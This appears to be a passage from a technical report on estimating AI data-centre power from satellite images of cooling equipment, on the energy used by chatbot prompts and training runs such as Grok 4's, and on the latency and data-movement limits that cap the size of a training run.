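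Next, the analyst counts the units and their fans, and measures the fans or the floor space of each unit. To estimate how much heat a unit can remove from these measurements, Epoch AI collected the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and fitted a regression, which gives the typical capacity of a unit with given features. The formula for air-cooled chillers uses the number of fans, and cooling towers have a separate formula. Errors in reading the photograph are fairly small. In an image with a resolution of 30 centimetres per pixel, a fan 5.5 metres across is about 18 pixels wide, and misjudging its width by one pixel changes its calculated area by 11 percent.

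Three equations lead from there to power:

total cooling capacity = capacity per unit × number of units

IT power = total cooling capacity ÷ cooling overhead

total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead accounts for heat from power supplies and lighting inside the building, which the cooling system has to remove along with the heat from the computing equipment. Total cooling capacity therefore lies between IT power and total facility power, so the overhead is between 1 and the peak PUE.

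### A worked example in Omaha

A photograph of one Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, shows seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. From this, Epoch AI's model gives a total cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, or about 15 megawatts per fan. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for Google, so the IT power must lie between 175 and 210 megawatts.

A permit document gives the towers' nominal capacity as 144,480 gallons of water a minute, which allows a check on the photograph. The heat that flowing water gives up is

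heat = mass per second × specific heat × drop in temperature,

where the specific heat of water, the energy needed to warm one kilogram by one kelvin, is about 4,186 joules. The permitted flow is about 9,115 kilograms a second. If the towers cool the water by 10 degrees Fahrenheit, or 5.56 kelvin, the heat is

9,115 × 4,186 × 5.56 ≈ 2.12 × 10⁸ watts,

or 212 megawatts. This differs from the model's figure by less than 1 percent.

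The agreement depends on the 5.56 kelvin temperature drop, which comes from an industry convention. Engineers rate cooling towers in "tons", and one ton means removing 15,000 British thermal units an hour (4,396 watts) from water flowing at 3 gallons a minute. That implies a drop of 10 degrees Fahrenheit (5.56 kelvin). If the water cooled by 4 kelvin instead, the same flow would carry 153 megawatts, and at 8 kelvin it would carry 305. The permit therefore confirms the towers' rated capacity, which the regression is meant to predict, but not how much heat the building gives off on a given day.

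### Colossus 2 and the gigawatt claim

On 17 January 2026 Elon Musk announced that Colossus 2 was operational and called it the world's first gigawatt training cluster. Two days later Epoch AI replied that the site didn't have enough cooling to run 550,000 Blackwell GPUs at full power, even in winter, when cold air makes cooling easier. Tom's Hardware reported that the site had only about 350 megawatts of cooling capacity.

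Running 550,000 GPUs would take 1.15 gigawatts of IT power at 2,090 watts each, the figure used above for OpenAI's GB200 chips. Cooling product specifications suggest that a unit's real capacity can be up to twice what Epoch AI's model predicts. Even at twice the predicted capacity, Colossus 2 could have removed only 700 megawatts of heat. The photograph was enough to refute the claim, although it couldn't show how much power the site was using.

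Better evidence came from the S-1 that SpaceX filed for a stock-market listing after acquiring xAI in February 2026. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, a page that tracks the site, the filing describes a first cluster of about 110,000 GB200 processors with 210 megawatts of "compute power", and a second of 110,000 GB300 processors with 220 megawatts. The next phase was to add at least 220,000 more GB300s and over 400 megawatts. Epoch AI takes "compute power" to mean the power of the GPU servers alone.

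| Date | Server power, from the filing | IT power, according to Epoch AI | Power that the cooling could support |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 210 MW | 239 MW | 200 MW (in September) |
| January 2026 | 210 MW | 239 MW | 350 MW |
| April 2026 | 430 MW | 490 MW | no figure published |
| June 2026 | at least 830 MW | 946 MW | 850 MW |

Each number in the third column is the number in the second multiplied by 1.14, the factor Epoch AI uses to convert server power into IT power. The 946 megawatts are therefore the company's own figures with a standard correction, so citing the filing to confirm them would be circular. Epoch AI used the photographs mainly to date each stage. The filing described the last stage as an expansion still to come, so Epoch AI also used the photographs to judge whether it had been completed. It concluded that SpaceX had finished the expansion by June because it found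 enough cooling for about 850 megawatts of IT power and enough gas turbines for about 900.

Those two readings are independent checks on the 946 megawatts, and they are 10 and 5 percent lower. The cooling figure cannot be literally correct, because a site cannot keep drawing more power than it can cool. The simplest explanation is ordinary error in the regression. The regression gives point estimates, so anyone who wants a firm upper bound has to add a margin.

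The January reading is the best test of the method because Epoch AI published it before the filing appeared. According to the later filing, the first cluster, the only one Epoch AI counts as running at that time, had about 210 megawatts of server power. Epoch AI converts this to 239 megawatts of IT power, well below the 350 megawatts of cooling. The surplus is expected because SpaceX was already installing equipment for the second cluster.

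SpaceX's *S-1/A*, an amended version of the filing, also contradicts Musk's announcement. It reports a "Nameplate Compute Draw" of 1.0 gigawatt for Colossus 1 and Colossus 2 together on 31 March 2026. This measure multiplies the number of installed GPUs by the full power draw of each and leaves out cooling and other building loads. Colossus 1 accounts for about 300 megawatts of the total, so Colossus 2 had at most about 700 megawatts of installed chips ten weeks after Musk called it a gigawatt cluster.

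That is still well above the 430 megawatts of servers that Epoch AI counted as running in early April. SpaceX's measure covers installed capacity, not consumption, so one possible explanation is that crews had installed part of the next phase but not yet switched it on.

Forecasts of the site's capacity were less accurate than readings from its cooling equipment. In November 2025 Epoch AI expected Colossus 2 to pass 1 gigawatt of total facility power in February 2026, but in January it changed the date to May. With a peak PUE of 1.4, Epoch's later figures imply a total of about 690 megawatts in early April and 1.3 gigawatts in mid-June, so the January forecast was about right and the November one was at least two months too early. The site's IT power was still below 1 gigawatt in November 2026.

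### From megawatts to chips

The filing also gave the number and type of chips. By June, Colossus 2 had 440,000 processors, each about 2.53 times as fast as an H100. That makes 1.11 million H100-equivalents, or 2.2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* gives 1.5 million for the same site, about a third more. With the lower figure, the upper bound on GPT-6 Astra's training compute would fall from 3.1 × 10²⁸ to 2.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

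Without such a disclosure, Epoch AI infers the type of chip from the site's owner and opening date, assuming that chips go into service one quarter after their sale. For a Google site that opened in early 2026, for example, it assumes a mix of two generations of TPU, Google's own AI chip. It then estimates the number of chips by dividing the site's IT power by the power needed per chip, including a share of the servers and networking. For chips not made by Nvidia, the power needed per chip is 1.74 times the chip's own rated power.

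Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 170 megawatts of IT power and 81,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimates that the chips are Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C. It multiplies each building's capacity by 76 percent, the reported share of racks in use across the Horinger New Area, the district around the campus. This step is uncertain because Huawei's own buildings may be fuller or emptier than the district average. If every rack were in use, the buildings would hold about a third more chips.

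The choice of chip matters even more. Epoch AI's figures imply about 2,100 watts per H100-equivalent at Horinger but only 850 at Colossus 2. An analyst who knew the power of both sites exactly but assumed they used the same chips would be wrong about the computing capacity of one of them by a factor of 2.5. Epoch AI expects Building 6 at Horinger to open in 2028 with a newer Ascend chip, raising the site's power by 63 percent from the level expected at the end of 2026 but its computing capacity by only 36 percent.

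If the power estimate is good to a factor of 1.4, the computing per watt to a factor of 1.5 and the rack occupancy to a factor of 1.3, the quadrature formula from the first section gives a combined factor of 1.8. The factors for computing per watt and rack occupancy are guesses for illustration. With these errors, the 81,000 could be anything from 45,000 to 146,000.

A range this wide still supports the main conclusion that Epoch AI's *AI data centers* draws about Horinger, that it has just 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. The difference in power alone makes Horinger much smaller, whatever chips it uses. Even if Huawei had filled every rack with Nvidia's GB200s, 170 megawatts would support only about 206,000 H100-equivalents. If the power estimate were also too low by a factor of 1.4, the total would be 288,000, or 26 percent of Colossus 2.

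Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, cited by the Federation of American Scientists, argued in late 2024 that satellite images reveal little about the number of chips, their type or the power they use. Horinger supports them on the number and type of chips, since Epoch AI had to take both from other evidence. But they were too pessimistic about power, at least for sites with visible cooling.

Photographs can also help show whether a building is in use. A satellite camera records different colours at slightly different moments, so a spinning fan leaves coloured smears on the image. Epoch AI used these smears, along with the state of construction and sometimes cars parked outside, to date the opening of three buildings at Horinger. In March 2026 Building 4 had cooling towers, but no water vapour was rising from them and a crane still stood over the roof. Epoch AI left the building out of its total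 until May.

### How accurate the estimates are

Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) repeats the organisation's general claim that about 80 percent of its estimates of IT power fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, 90 percent of the estimates should fall within a factor of about 1.5. That range is much narrower than the factor of 3 Epoch AI allows for its best-graded estimates of training compute.

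There is little evidence for the claim. Epoch AI has obtained the true cooling capacity for only two sites, and its model's estimates were nearly exact for both. But a method that got within its stated range only half the time would still pass two such tests a quarter of the time. At other sites, Epoch AI compared the model's estimates with reference values, such as the IT power implied by a known number of chips. The estimates were between 77 and 118 percent of the reference values, which also contain errors. Epoch AI also tuned the model on these data, so it may well be less accurate at the next site.

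Even perfect photographs would leave some error, because the heat a chiller removes depends on conditions such as the temperature of the outside air and of the liquid it cools. This variation explains the possible error of a factor of 2 in either direction. Epoch AI hasn't seen an error that large in practice, except in cases like Fairwater, where it assumed the wrong type of equipment.

Estimates based only on cooling equipment can span a wide range, as they did for Colossus 1, the older site in Memphis. Epoch AI calculated a capacity of roughly 200 to 500 megawatts from its chillers and towers, according to a Federation of American Scientists publication whose author had worked on the database. The local utility was supplying 150 megawatts in May 2025 and expected to add another 150 that autumn. When Anthropic rented the whole site in May 2026, it announced more than 300 megawatts of capacity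 and over 220,000 GPUs.

Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* gives 340 megawatts, which is within the cooling range and close to Anthropic's figure. But this estimate rises with the GPU counts that Musk disclosed, so its accuracy is only weak evidence for the cooling model. Epoch AI considers it more reliable to multiply the number of chips by the power of their servers, but chip counts are harder to obtain.

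Combining several kinds of evidence can narrow the range. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI has six estimates of total facility power per building, some from direct reports and others from its cooling and chip models. They range from 139 to 190 megawatts, and Epoch AI judged 147 the most trustworthy. The six estimates are probably not all independent, because a reported power figure and a reported chip count can come from the same company.

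Permits are another source. US operators normally need an air-quality permit for their diesel backup generators, and the application lists the number of generators and the power of each. Backup capacity often matches the site's peak power, but the largest AI data centres increasingly install much less, in which case an estimate based on the generators would be too low. Permits also describe plans, which can change after approval.

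Errors of this size make close rankings unreliable. In November 2026 Epoch AI ranked Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle site first, with 1,037 megawatts of IT power, ahead of Colossus 2 with 946 and Abilene with 824. New Carlisle's figure is only 26 percent above Abilene's, so an ordinary error in either estimate could reverse their order. Sites may also run below full capacity, so ranking them by the electricity they use could produce a different order.

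### Sites the method misses

Some large data centres have no visible cooling systems. Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious fans outside, yet one can house tens of thousands of Trainium chips, Amazon's own AI processors. Epoch AI's cooling model doesn't cover these buildings, and an analyst who assumed they used little power because no fans were visible would set the upper bound far too low. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as operators pack more power into each building, because the volume of air needed grows in proportion to the heat.

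Temporary equipment can have a similar effect. Epoch AI predicts that Colossus 2 will have about 1.39 gigawatts of permanent cooling in early 2027 and that mobile coolers could raise this enough to support 1.5 gigawatts. A limit based on an image taken before the mobile coolers arrived would be too low a few weeks later.

Epoch AI also has to find a site before it can measure it. Its database started in November 2025 with 13 American data centres, which held about 15 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, and by September 2026 it covered 86 sites and 44 percent. The current figure, 46 percent, is the capacity of known sites as a share of the estimated capacity of all the AI chips that manufacturers have sold. Epoch AI thinks that much of the missing capacity may be in data centres below 100 megawatts, which are numerous and attract less attention. If so, the gap affects estimates of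 total computing capacity much more than estimates of the largest single site's size.

Even when Epoch AI has measured a site well, it may not know who uses the chips, because cloud companies often keep their rental agreements secret. Colossus 2 has three publicly known users, SpaceXAI, Anthropic and Cursor. The site's 2.2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s limits what any one of them can train there, but each company's share depends on contracts, which satellite images don't show.

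## The electricity used by a prompt and by a training run

The electricity used by one chatbot answer or one training run can't be worked out from a data centre's total power alone. Outsiders estimated both for years before any large developer published a measurement. For a typical chatbot answer, the best-known estimate fell from about 3 watt-hours in 2023 to about 0.3 in early 2025, and later that year OpenAI and Google both disclosed figures close to the lower estimate.

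### From parameters to watt-hours

Epoch AI's *How much energy does ChatGPT use*, published in February 2025, bases its estimate on GPT-4o, OpenAI's main chatbot model at the time. OpenAI hadn't disclosed the model's size, so Epoch AI assumed 100 billion active parameters. It also assumed an answer of 500 tokens, or about 400 words. At 2 FLOP per active parameter per token, the answer takes

500 × 2 × 100 × 10⁹ = 10¹⁴ FLOP.

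An H100 running at its 16-bit peak would do this in a tenth of a second. But utilisation is low when a model generates text, so Epoch AI assumed 10 percent, which raises the time to one second. Including its share of the power used by the server and the building, an H100 draws up to 1,500 watts, and Epoch AI assumed an average of 70 percent of that. One second at 1,050 watts is 1,050 joules. A watt-hour is 3,600 joules, so generating the answer uses about 0.3 watt-hours.

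The 10 percent utilisation is hard to observe, so Epoch AI checked it against prices. Anyone can download Llama 3.1 405B and sell access to it, so competition should keep the price close to cost. Generating a million tokens with this model takes 8.1 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. At $2 per H100-hour and full 8-bit speed, that would cost about 22 cents, but sellers charged $3.50 on average. If sellers spent the whole price on renting chips, the chips ran at about 6 percent of their 8-bit peak, which is 13 percent of the 16-bit peak used in the estimate. If sellers made a profit, the true utilisation was higher.

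Epoch AI deliberately chose inputs that err towards high energy use. For example, it assumed longer answers than the average of under 270 tokens in a collection of chatbot conversations it cites. Other plausible inputs give 0.1 to 4 watt-hours, so the older estimate of 3 watt-hours is near the top of that range.

### Where the factor of ten came from

The researcher Alex de Vries published the figure of 3 watt-hours in the journal *Joule* in October 2023. In *Misinformation by Omission*, Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues (2025) trace it to a remark by John Hennessy, the chairman of Google's parent company Alphabet, that an exchange with a language model probably cost ten times as much as a standard search. Google had put a search at 0.3 watt-hours in 2009, which gives 3 watt-hours when multiplied by ten. But Hennessy was talking about cost, he had no connection with OpenAI, and the search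 figure was 14 years old.

Epoch AI traces the figure to a different source, an estimate of ChatGPT's computing costs by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which de Vries converted into energy. The inputs to that calculation can be compared with Epoch AI's own:

| Input | 3 Wh estimate | 0.3 Wh estimate | Effect on energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens generated | 2,000 | 500 | 4× |
| Active parameters | 175 billion | 100 billion | 1.75× |
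| Chip | A100 | H100 | about 1.7× |
| Power draw | 100% of peak | 70% of peak | 1.4× |

We estimated the chip's effect from the ratio of the two chips' peak 16-bit FLOP per joule, using 312 trillion FLOP/s at 800 watts for the A100. Together, the four differences would make the older estimate 17 times higher, but it is only ten times higher, so another input must have partly offset them. SemiAnalysis probably assumed better utilisation.

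The length of the answer was the biggest cause of the gap, as Epoch AI also concludes. The older calculation also included 4,000 tokens of input, while Epoch AI treated the input as negligible because most people type short questions.

If we correct only the answer length and the power draw, the 3 watt-hours fall to about 0.5. On these assumptions, the original figure was about six times too high when de Vries published it, and newer chips and smaller models account for the rest of the tenfold gap.

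By then the figure had spread widely. Luccioni and colleagues examined 100 news articles about ChatGPT's energy consumption in April 2025. Of these, 53 percent cited the 3 watt-hour figure or the comparison with ten searches, and only 5 percent called for caution or transparency.

Direct measurements can also mislead. In 2022, Sasha Luccioni and two co-authors measured about 4 watt-hours per query for BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters. But Epoch AI points out that their system handled only 558 requests an hour, one at a time. Commercial services process requests in batches, so a chip can use parameters for many answers each time it fetches them from memory. The measurement was a poor guide to ChatGPT's energy use because BLOOM was running as a lightly used research system.

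### What OpenAI and Google disclosed

In June 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the average ChatGPT query uses about 0.34 watt-hours (quoted in Willison 2025). This is close to Epoch AI's estimate, but Altman didn't say which models or equipment the figure covered. Mytton, in *ChatGPT energy usage is 0.34 Wh per query*, welcomed a number to compare with the estimates but objected that the statement left out much. For example, if Altman's figure covers only the AI chips, the total could be around 0.6 watt-hours, based on the ratio of total energy to chip energy that Google later reported.

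Google's disclosure came in August 2025 and explained its method. Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, recorded the power drawn by the machines that serve the Gemini app. They included the supporting models that rank, classify and route prompts, and divided the energy by the number of prompts. For May 2025 they reported a median of 0.24 watt-hours per text prompt:

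- 0.14 for the AI chips;
- 0.06 for the ordinary processors and memory that support them;
- 0.02 for idle machines that Google keeps ready for surges and failures;
- 0.02 for cooling and other building loads.

The figure leaves out training, data storage, users' devices and the external network that carries prompts to Google. It also covers only text prompts, so it can't be applied to images or video.

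Elsworth and colleagues show how much the result depends on what is counted. When they counted only the AI chips in the most efficient tenth of Google's data centres, the same median fell to 0.10 watt-hours. They also compared two published measurements of Llama 3.1 70B, a smaller version of Meta's model, and found a sixfold difference in energy per prompt.

Outsiders can't check Google's figure, because the paper doesn't give the number of prompts, their length or the mean energy. The paper reports that energy per median prompt fell 33-fold in a year, which implies about 8 watt-hours in May 2024, far above de Vries's estimate. Elsworth and colleagues attribute most of the fall to better models and a smaller part to keeping machines busier. Moving most users to a smaller model could also lower the median sharply, even if each model's energy use stayed the same.

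The paper's carbon figure is also open to objection because it includes Google's clean energy purchases, which lower the assumed emissions from 345 grams per kilowatt-hour to 94. This adjustment doesn't affect the electricity figure.

### Long answers, documents and agents

To get Google's median, Elsworth and colleagues calculate the average energy per prompt for each model, rank the models by that average, and report the average for the model that serves the middle prompt. The result is therefore not the median of individual prompts' energy use. The researchers prefer it to the overall mean because a few prompts, such as those with very high token counts, use a disproportionate amount of energy.

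The median is reasonable for describing a typical prompt, but multiplying it by the number of prompts doesn't give total energy use. Suppose that 60 percent of prompts go to a model that averages 0.24 watt-hours per prompt and 40 percent go to one that averages 5. The median is 0.24, but the mean is 2.1. If the second model's energy use doubled, the median would stay the same.

The capacity of OpenAI's fleet sets an upper bound on the mean electricity used per message. At the end of 2024, the fleet had a capacity of 0.6 gigawatts, so it could use at most 14.4 gigawatt-hours a day. ChatGPT users were sending about 1 billion messages a day, according to figures Epoch AI cites, so the average message used at most about 14 watt-hours. If each message used 0.3 watt-hours, the messages would have needed 12.5 megawatts, or 2 percent of the fleet's capacity. Even if only half of the fleet was running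 finished models, and some of that half was idle, short chatbot answers were probably a small part of the fleet's work.

A prompt uses much more energy when its input is long. Epoch AI estimates that a 10,000-token document raises the total to about 2.5 watt-hours, and a 100,000-token document to almost 40. The energy rises faster than the length because of the attention step. Epoch AI expected better methods to reduce this energy use. A chatbot that stores its intermediate results also doesn't have to process the document again for each follow-up question.

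Reasoning models use more energy because they generate long chains of intermediate text. In an informal test of five questions, Epoch AI found that OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini generated about 2.5 times as many tokens as GPT-4o. More recently, *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) measured energy use during the development of Olmo 3, a family of open models. The reasoning models' answers averaged more than 10,000 tokens during reinforcement learning.

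For the 32-billion-parameter version, Epoch AI's method gives about 2.3 watt-hours per 10,000-token answer, assuming 10 percent utilisation and the power draw that Morrison and colleagues report. Their energy data suggest a higher figure. Generating the answers took about 86,000 kilowatt-hours, and the model then trained on about 18.7 billion tokens. That works out to about 46 watt-hours per 10,000-token answer if nearly all the generated text went into training, and less if the developers discarded many answers. The answers were to training problems, which may be harder than most users' questions.

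*What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) estimates that a free chatbot uses about 0.6 watt-hours to answer a 100-word prompt, including a share of the energy used to develop the model. Agents such as Claude Code, which carry out longer tasks by themselves, use substantially more, but Ostrovsky gives no number. As a rough illustration, an agent that reads 100,000 tokens and writes 20,000 would use about 52 watt-hours under Epoch AI's assumptions for GPT-4o, more than 200 times Google's median.

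### Grok 4's training run

For a training run, the calculation starts with chip-hours, which Epoch AI puts at 246 million for Grok 4. With 0.7 kilowatts per H100 and a factor of 1.82 for the rest of the server, the electricity comes to

246 × 10⁶ × 0.7 × 1.82 ≈ 313 × 10⁶ kilowatt-hours,

or 313 gigawatt-hours. Epoch AI's published figure is 310, but the close match is a coincidence. The simple calculation leaves out cooling, which would raise the total, and assumes that the servers always draw their maximum power, which makes it too high. Epoch AI instead multiplies the chip power by 2.03 for all other computing hardware, by a PUE of 1.2 and by about 0.75 for average rather than peak draw. The product of those three factors is 1.83, almost the same as the server overhead alone.

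Changing these assumptions moves the total as follows:

| Overhead for other hardware | PUE | Average draw | Electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.82 | left out | 100% of peak | 313 GWh |
| 1.82 | 1.2 | 100% of peak | 376 GWh |
| 1.82 | 1.08 | 75% of peak | 254 GWh |
| 1.82 | 1.2 | 75% of peak | 282 GWh |
| 1.82 | 1.4 | 75% of peak | 329 GWh |
| 2.03 | 1.2 | 75% of peak | 315 GWh |

Olmo 3 provides a partial check on Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. Morrison and colleagues report that the main training run of the 32-billion-parameter model took about 1.05 million H100-hours and used 1,423 megawatt-hours, or 1.36 kilowatt-hours per chip-hour. At that rate, Grok 4 would have used 333 gigawatt-hours, 7 percent more than the estimate. The researchers measured the chips' power, and their figures imply an average of about 650 watts, or 93 percent of the maximum. But they took the overhead for other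 hardware from Epoch AI, so the comparison doesn't test that factor.

Reinforcement learning makes less difference to electricity than to FLOP, because a chip doing little useful arithmetic can still draw a lot of power. In Olmo 3's reinforcement learning, the chips that updated the model spent about 75 percent of their time waiting for new answers and drew only 130 to 220 watts, while the chips that generated the answers drew an estimated 600 watts. The final post-training of the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model used 1.02 kilowatt-hours per chip-hour, a quarter less than the main run. If half of Grok 4's chip-hours used electricity at that rate and half at the rate of Olmo's main run, Grok 4's total would be 292 gigawatt-hours.

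The chip-hours are the main uncertainty in the Grok 4 estimate. If they were wrong by a factor of 2, the total could be from 155 to 620 gigawatt-hours, a wider range than any in the table. The estimate also covers only the final model, so it leaves out experiments and failed runs. For Olmo 3, these accounted for 82 percent of the chip-hours, excluding the generation of synthetic data.

### An estimate that was 88 times too high

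*Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum, 2019) estimated the energy needed to train several language models. Its highest estimate was for a neural architecture search, in which software tries thousands of model designs to find a better one. Google researchers had used such a search to develop the Evolved Transformer, an improved version of the Transformer.

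The Google team had reported 979 million training steps in total. Strubell and colleagues knew that the large version of the original Transformer took 84 hours for 300,000 steps on eight P100 chips, so at that speed the search would take about 274,000 hours. They multiplied this by 1.515 kilowatts for the chips and their server, and by a PUE of 1.58:

274,120 × 1.515 × 1.58 ≈ 656,000 kilowatt-hours.

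At the average emissions rate of US electricity, this came to 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, about as much as five cars emit over their lifetimes, including fuel.

Two years later Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021), in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, put the search's actual use at 7,500 kilowatt-hours and 3.2 tonnes. Most of the authors worked at Google, and they included the team behind the search, so they had access to its records. They traced the difference to four assumptions:

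| Assumption in 2019 | What Google had done | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Each step used the large Transformer | It used the smaller base version | 2.3× |
| Each step processed a full-size batch of text | The batches were an eighth as large | 8× |
| The search ran on P100 chips | It ran on Google's own TPU v2 chips | 3.3× |
| PUE was 1.58 | PUE was 1.10 | 1.4× |

The product is 88. If the errors had been independent, the quadrature formula from the first section would have given a combined factor of about 13. The actual error was much larger because all four assumptions raised the estimate.

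Only the first two assumptions were mistakes about the search itself. The Google team had saved money by testing designs on a small stand-in task, but Strubell and colleagues had treated every step as full-size. This made their estimate 18.7 times too high even for the average data centre they modelled. The remaining factor of 4.7 comes from the difference between that hypothetical data centre and Google's. Patterson and colleagues acknowledged that the original paper had scattered the necessary details across several subsections, and that Strubell's team had tried hard to get the number right.

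The 2019 paper came close to the correct answer in another row of the same table, which listed the search as 32,623 hours on a TPU. Strubell and colleagues left the energy blank because Google hadn't published the chip's power draw. With the 208 watts and the PUE of 1.10 that Google later disclosed, that row gives 7,500 kilowatt-hours. The table also estimated that renting chips for the search would cost $0.9 to $3.2 million on P100s but only $44,000 to $147,000 on TPUs. These estimates for the same work differed by a factor of more than 20, which suggested that one of them might rest on a wrong assumption.

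News reports then made the error worse by presenting the figure, which was for an architecture search, as the footprint of training a single AI model. Developers rarely run such a search, and they can reuse its result. Google used the result of this one, the Evolved Transformer, in its chatbot Meena, and Patterson and colleagues calculate that this saved about 15 times the emissions of the search.

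*Misinformation by Omission*, which Strubell wrote with Luccioni and others in 2025, argues that the 2019 paper addressed specialists who would understand what the estimate covered, and that the public misread it after one of the paper's authors posted the table on social media. It points out that the 2019 paper put one training workload at only 26 pounds (12 kilograms) of emissions. It describes the assumptions behind the "five cars" figure but doesn't address the mistake about the stand-in task.

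They also argue that the figure is now too low for many large language models. Meta reported 11,390 tonnes for its Llama 3 family, 40 times the 2019 estimate. Epoch AI puts Grok 4 at about 150,000 tonnes, more than 500 times that estimate.

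## How large a single training run can get: latency, data movement and duration

A developer who wants a larger training run than Grok 4's can use more chips or run them for longer. Both options have limits, even with unlimited money. As the number of chips grows, each chip spends more of its time waiting for data, until adding chips no longer shortens the run. A run that lasts too long falls behind runs that started later with better chips and methods.

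### Steps that have to happen in order

Training processes text in batches. The chips run the model forwards and backwards over one batch and use the result to adjust the parameters. They can't start the next batch until this is done, because it needs the adjusted parameters. Each round is called a step, and the batch size is the number of tokens in it. OpenAI's GPT-3 and the open model Falcon-180B both used batches of about 4 million tokens.

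Within a step, different chips can process different tokens at the same time. But the layers have to run in order, because each one takes the output of the layer before. So however many chips the developer has,

minimum duration = (tokens ÷ batch size) × layers × delay per layer,

where the delay per layer is the shortest time in which the chips can take a batch forwards and backwards through one layer.

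### The critical batch size

Larger batches reduce the number of training steps, but only up to a point. In each step, the chips use the batch to estimate which change to the parameters would reduce the model's error. A small batch gives a noisy estimate, and doubling the batch improves it enough to halve the number of steps needed to reach the same error. Once the estimate is precise, extra tokens improve it little. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) defines the critical batch size as the point beyond which the number of steps falls much more slowly than the batch grows.

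Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, use a formula that OpenAI researchers proposed in 2018:

improvement per step = greatest possible improvement ÷ (1 + critical batch size ÷ batch size).

At the critical batch size, a step achieves half of the greatest possible improvement. A batch ten times larger achieves 91 percent of it, so each step uses ten times as much computation for 1.8 times the improvement.

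The critical batch size also changes during training. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) measured it in two OLMo models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. In both, it was close to zero at the start, rose quickly and then levelled off. The researchers then retrained the smaller model, starting with small batches and enlarging them as training went on. It reached a slightly lower error than in its original training run, with 43 percent fewer steps.

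### The latency wall

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph use the minimum duration to calculate the largest possible run. Even a tiny matrix multiplication takes a chip some time to start and finish, which they measured at about 4.5 microseconds on an A100, the predecessor of the H100. Chips that share a multiplication also have to exchange their results, which takes a similar time, so the researchers assume 9 microseconds per multiplication in total. Their simplified model has two multiplications per layer in each of the forward and backward passes, which makes 36 microseconds per layer.

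With 100 layers, a step takes at least 3.6 milliseconds. A three-month run therefore has room for about 2.2 billion steps or, at 4 million tokens each, 8.6 × 10¹⁵ tokens. To get from tokens to compute, the researchers use the "Chinchilla" scaling law of 2022, by which a model makes the best use of its training compute with about 20 tokens per parameter. The largest model then has 430 trillion parameters, and its training compute is

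6 × 4.3 × 10¹⁴ × 8.6 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 2.2 × 10³¹ FLOP.

This limit is called the latency wall, and adding chips can't raise it. Doing that much computing in three months would take about 1.5 billion H100s, even if they all ran at their full 8-bit peak. That is roughly a thousand times the capacity of Colossus 2.

The figure is rough because errors in the inputs have a large effect. The largest model's size is proportional to the batch size and the run length, and inversely proportional to the number of layers and the delay. Compute grows with the square of the model's size, so a threefold error in any of these inputs changes the result ninefold. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider their estimates accurate to within one or two orders of magnitude.

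The wall also depends on using 20 tokens per parameter. The number of steps limits the number of tokens, so a developer who uses more tokens per parameter has to train a smaller model. At 400 tokens per active parameter, the ratio DeepSeek used for V3, the wall drops to 1.1 × 10³⁰ FLOP.

### Epoch AI's higher and lower figures

In a separate study of what could limit training by 2030, Epoch AI put the latency wall between 3 × 10³⁰ and 1 × 10³² FLOP. One of its calculations gives a largest model of 700 trillion parameters and a wall of 6 × 10³¹ FLOP. Its inputs are very different from those of Erdil and Schneider-Joseph:

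| Input | Erdil and Schneider-Joseph | Epoch AI | Effect on the largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run length | 3 months | 9 months | 3× larger |
| Batch size | 4 million tokens | 60 million tokens | 15× larger |
| Layers | 100 | about 900 | 9× smaller |
| Delay per layer | 36 µs | 120 µs | 3.3× smaller |

Together the four differences make the model only about 1.5 times larger. The 900 layers follow from Epoch AI's rule for how depth grows with model size. Its delay is longer partly because it counts four multiplications per layer in each direction instead of two. The batch size is a rumoured figure for GPT-4.

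The 120-microsecond delay applies if all the chips that share a multiplication are in the same server. A very large run would have to spread each multiplication over many servers, which raises the delay to about 400 microseconds with a standard network and lowers the wall to 7 × 10³⁰ FLOP.

The agreement between the two analyses is weak evidence that either is right, because their differences happen to cancel. Epoch AI also took the 4.5-microsecond figure from Erdil and Schneider-Joseph and used the same 20 tokens per parameter, so the two are not fully independent.

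### Why chips lose efficiency much earlier

Long before a run reaches the latency wall, its chips start to wait for data, because splitting a matrix multiplication among more chips increases the data moved per operation. We can picture the multiplication as a block whose three sides are the number of tokens and the two dimensions of the parameter matrix. The arithmetic is proportional to the block's volume, while the data to fetch and send is proportional to its surface area. If a developer cuts a cube into eight smaller cubes and gives each to a different chip, each chip does an eighth of the arithmetic but moves a quarter of the data, so the data moved per operation doubles.

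A chip can fetch the next numbers while it works on the current ones, so moving data adds no time unless it takes longer than the arithmetic. An H100 can do about 299 multiply-adds at 8 bits in the time it takes to move one byte to or from its main memory. It therefore needs matrices of at least about 900 by 900 to avoid waiting for data.

Developers have four ways to divide the work:

- **Data parallelism** gives each group of chips different tokens. The groups exchange results once per step.
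- **Tensor parallelism** splits each parameter matrix between chips, which have to exchange results after every one or two multiplications.
- **Pipeline parallelism** gives each chip different layers. To keep all the chips busy, the developer has to cut the batch into many small pieces and send them through one after another.
- **Expert parallelism** puts the experts of a mixture-of-experts model on different chips.

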